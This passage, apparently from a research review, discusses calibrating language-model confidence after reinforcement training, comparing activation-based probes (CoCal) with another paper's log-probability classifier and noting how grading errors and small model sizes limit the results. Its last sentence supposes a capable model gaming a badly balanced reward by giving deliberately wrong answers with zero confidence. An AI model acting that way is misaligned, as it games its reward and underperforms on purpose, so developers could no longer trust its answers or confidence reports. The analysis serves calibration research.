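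The researchers also trained an identical network after GRPO had finished, on the same number of new responses from the final model. It estimated confidence less accurately than CoCal, and the difference was larger on factual questions. This supports learning from responses throughout training, although the new and old responses also differed in how many mistakes they contained.

The result conflicts with a claim in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. That paper trained a classifier after GRPO, found an average AUROC of only 0.575 and concluded that RLVR had distorted the model's internal representations. But its classifier used token log-probabilities, not activations. CoCal's much higher AUROC shows that activations can still contain information about correctness after training that rewards only correctness. The linear probe in the HotpotQA experiment did poorly, so CoCal's result may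 depend on the task and on the size of the network that processes the activations.

CoCal requires access to the model's activations, and it does not change the confidence the model states. A developer can use it to decide which answers to check or withhold, but a user who asks the model how sure it is would not benefit.

### Checkable answers and small models

All these methods need a reliable way to mark training answers right or wrong. Damani and colleagues found that marking errors could make training on mathematics unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. Such errors also distort the confidence a model learns. If a checker rejects one in ten correct answers, a model that is always right gets the highest reward by stating 90% confidence. Open-ended advice has no answer key. A learned reward model could mark it instead, but the reward model's errors and biases would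 then affect which answers count as right.

The experiments also used small models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters and none with more than 14 billion. Fan and colleagues report that CREDO's calibration advantage grew as model size increased from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to predict what would happen in the largest commercial systems. A more capable model might better estimate its chances of being correct, but it might also more easily exploit a badly balanced reward by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence.
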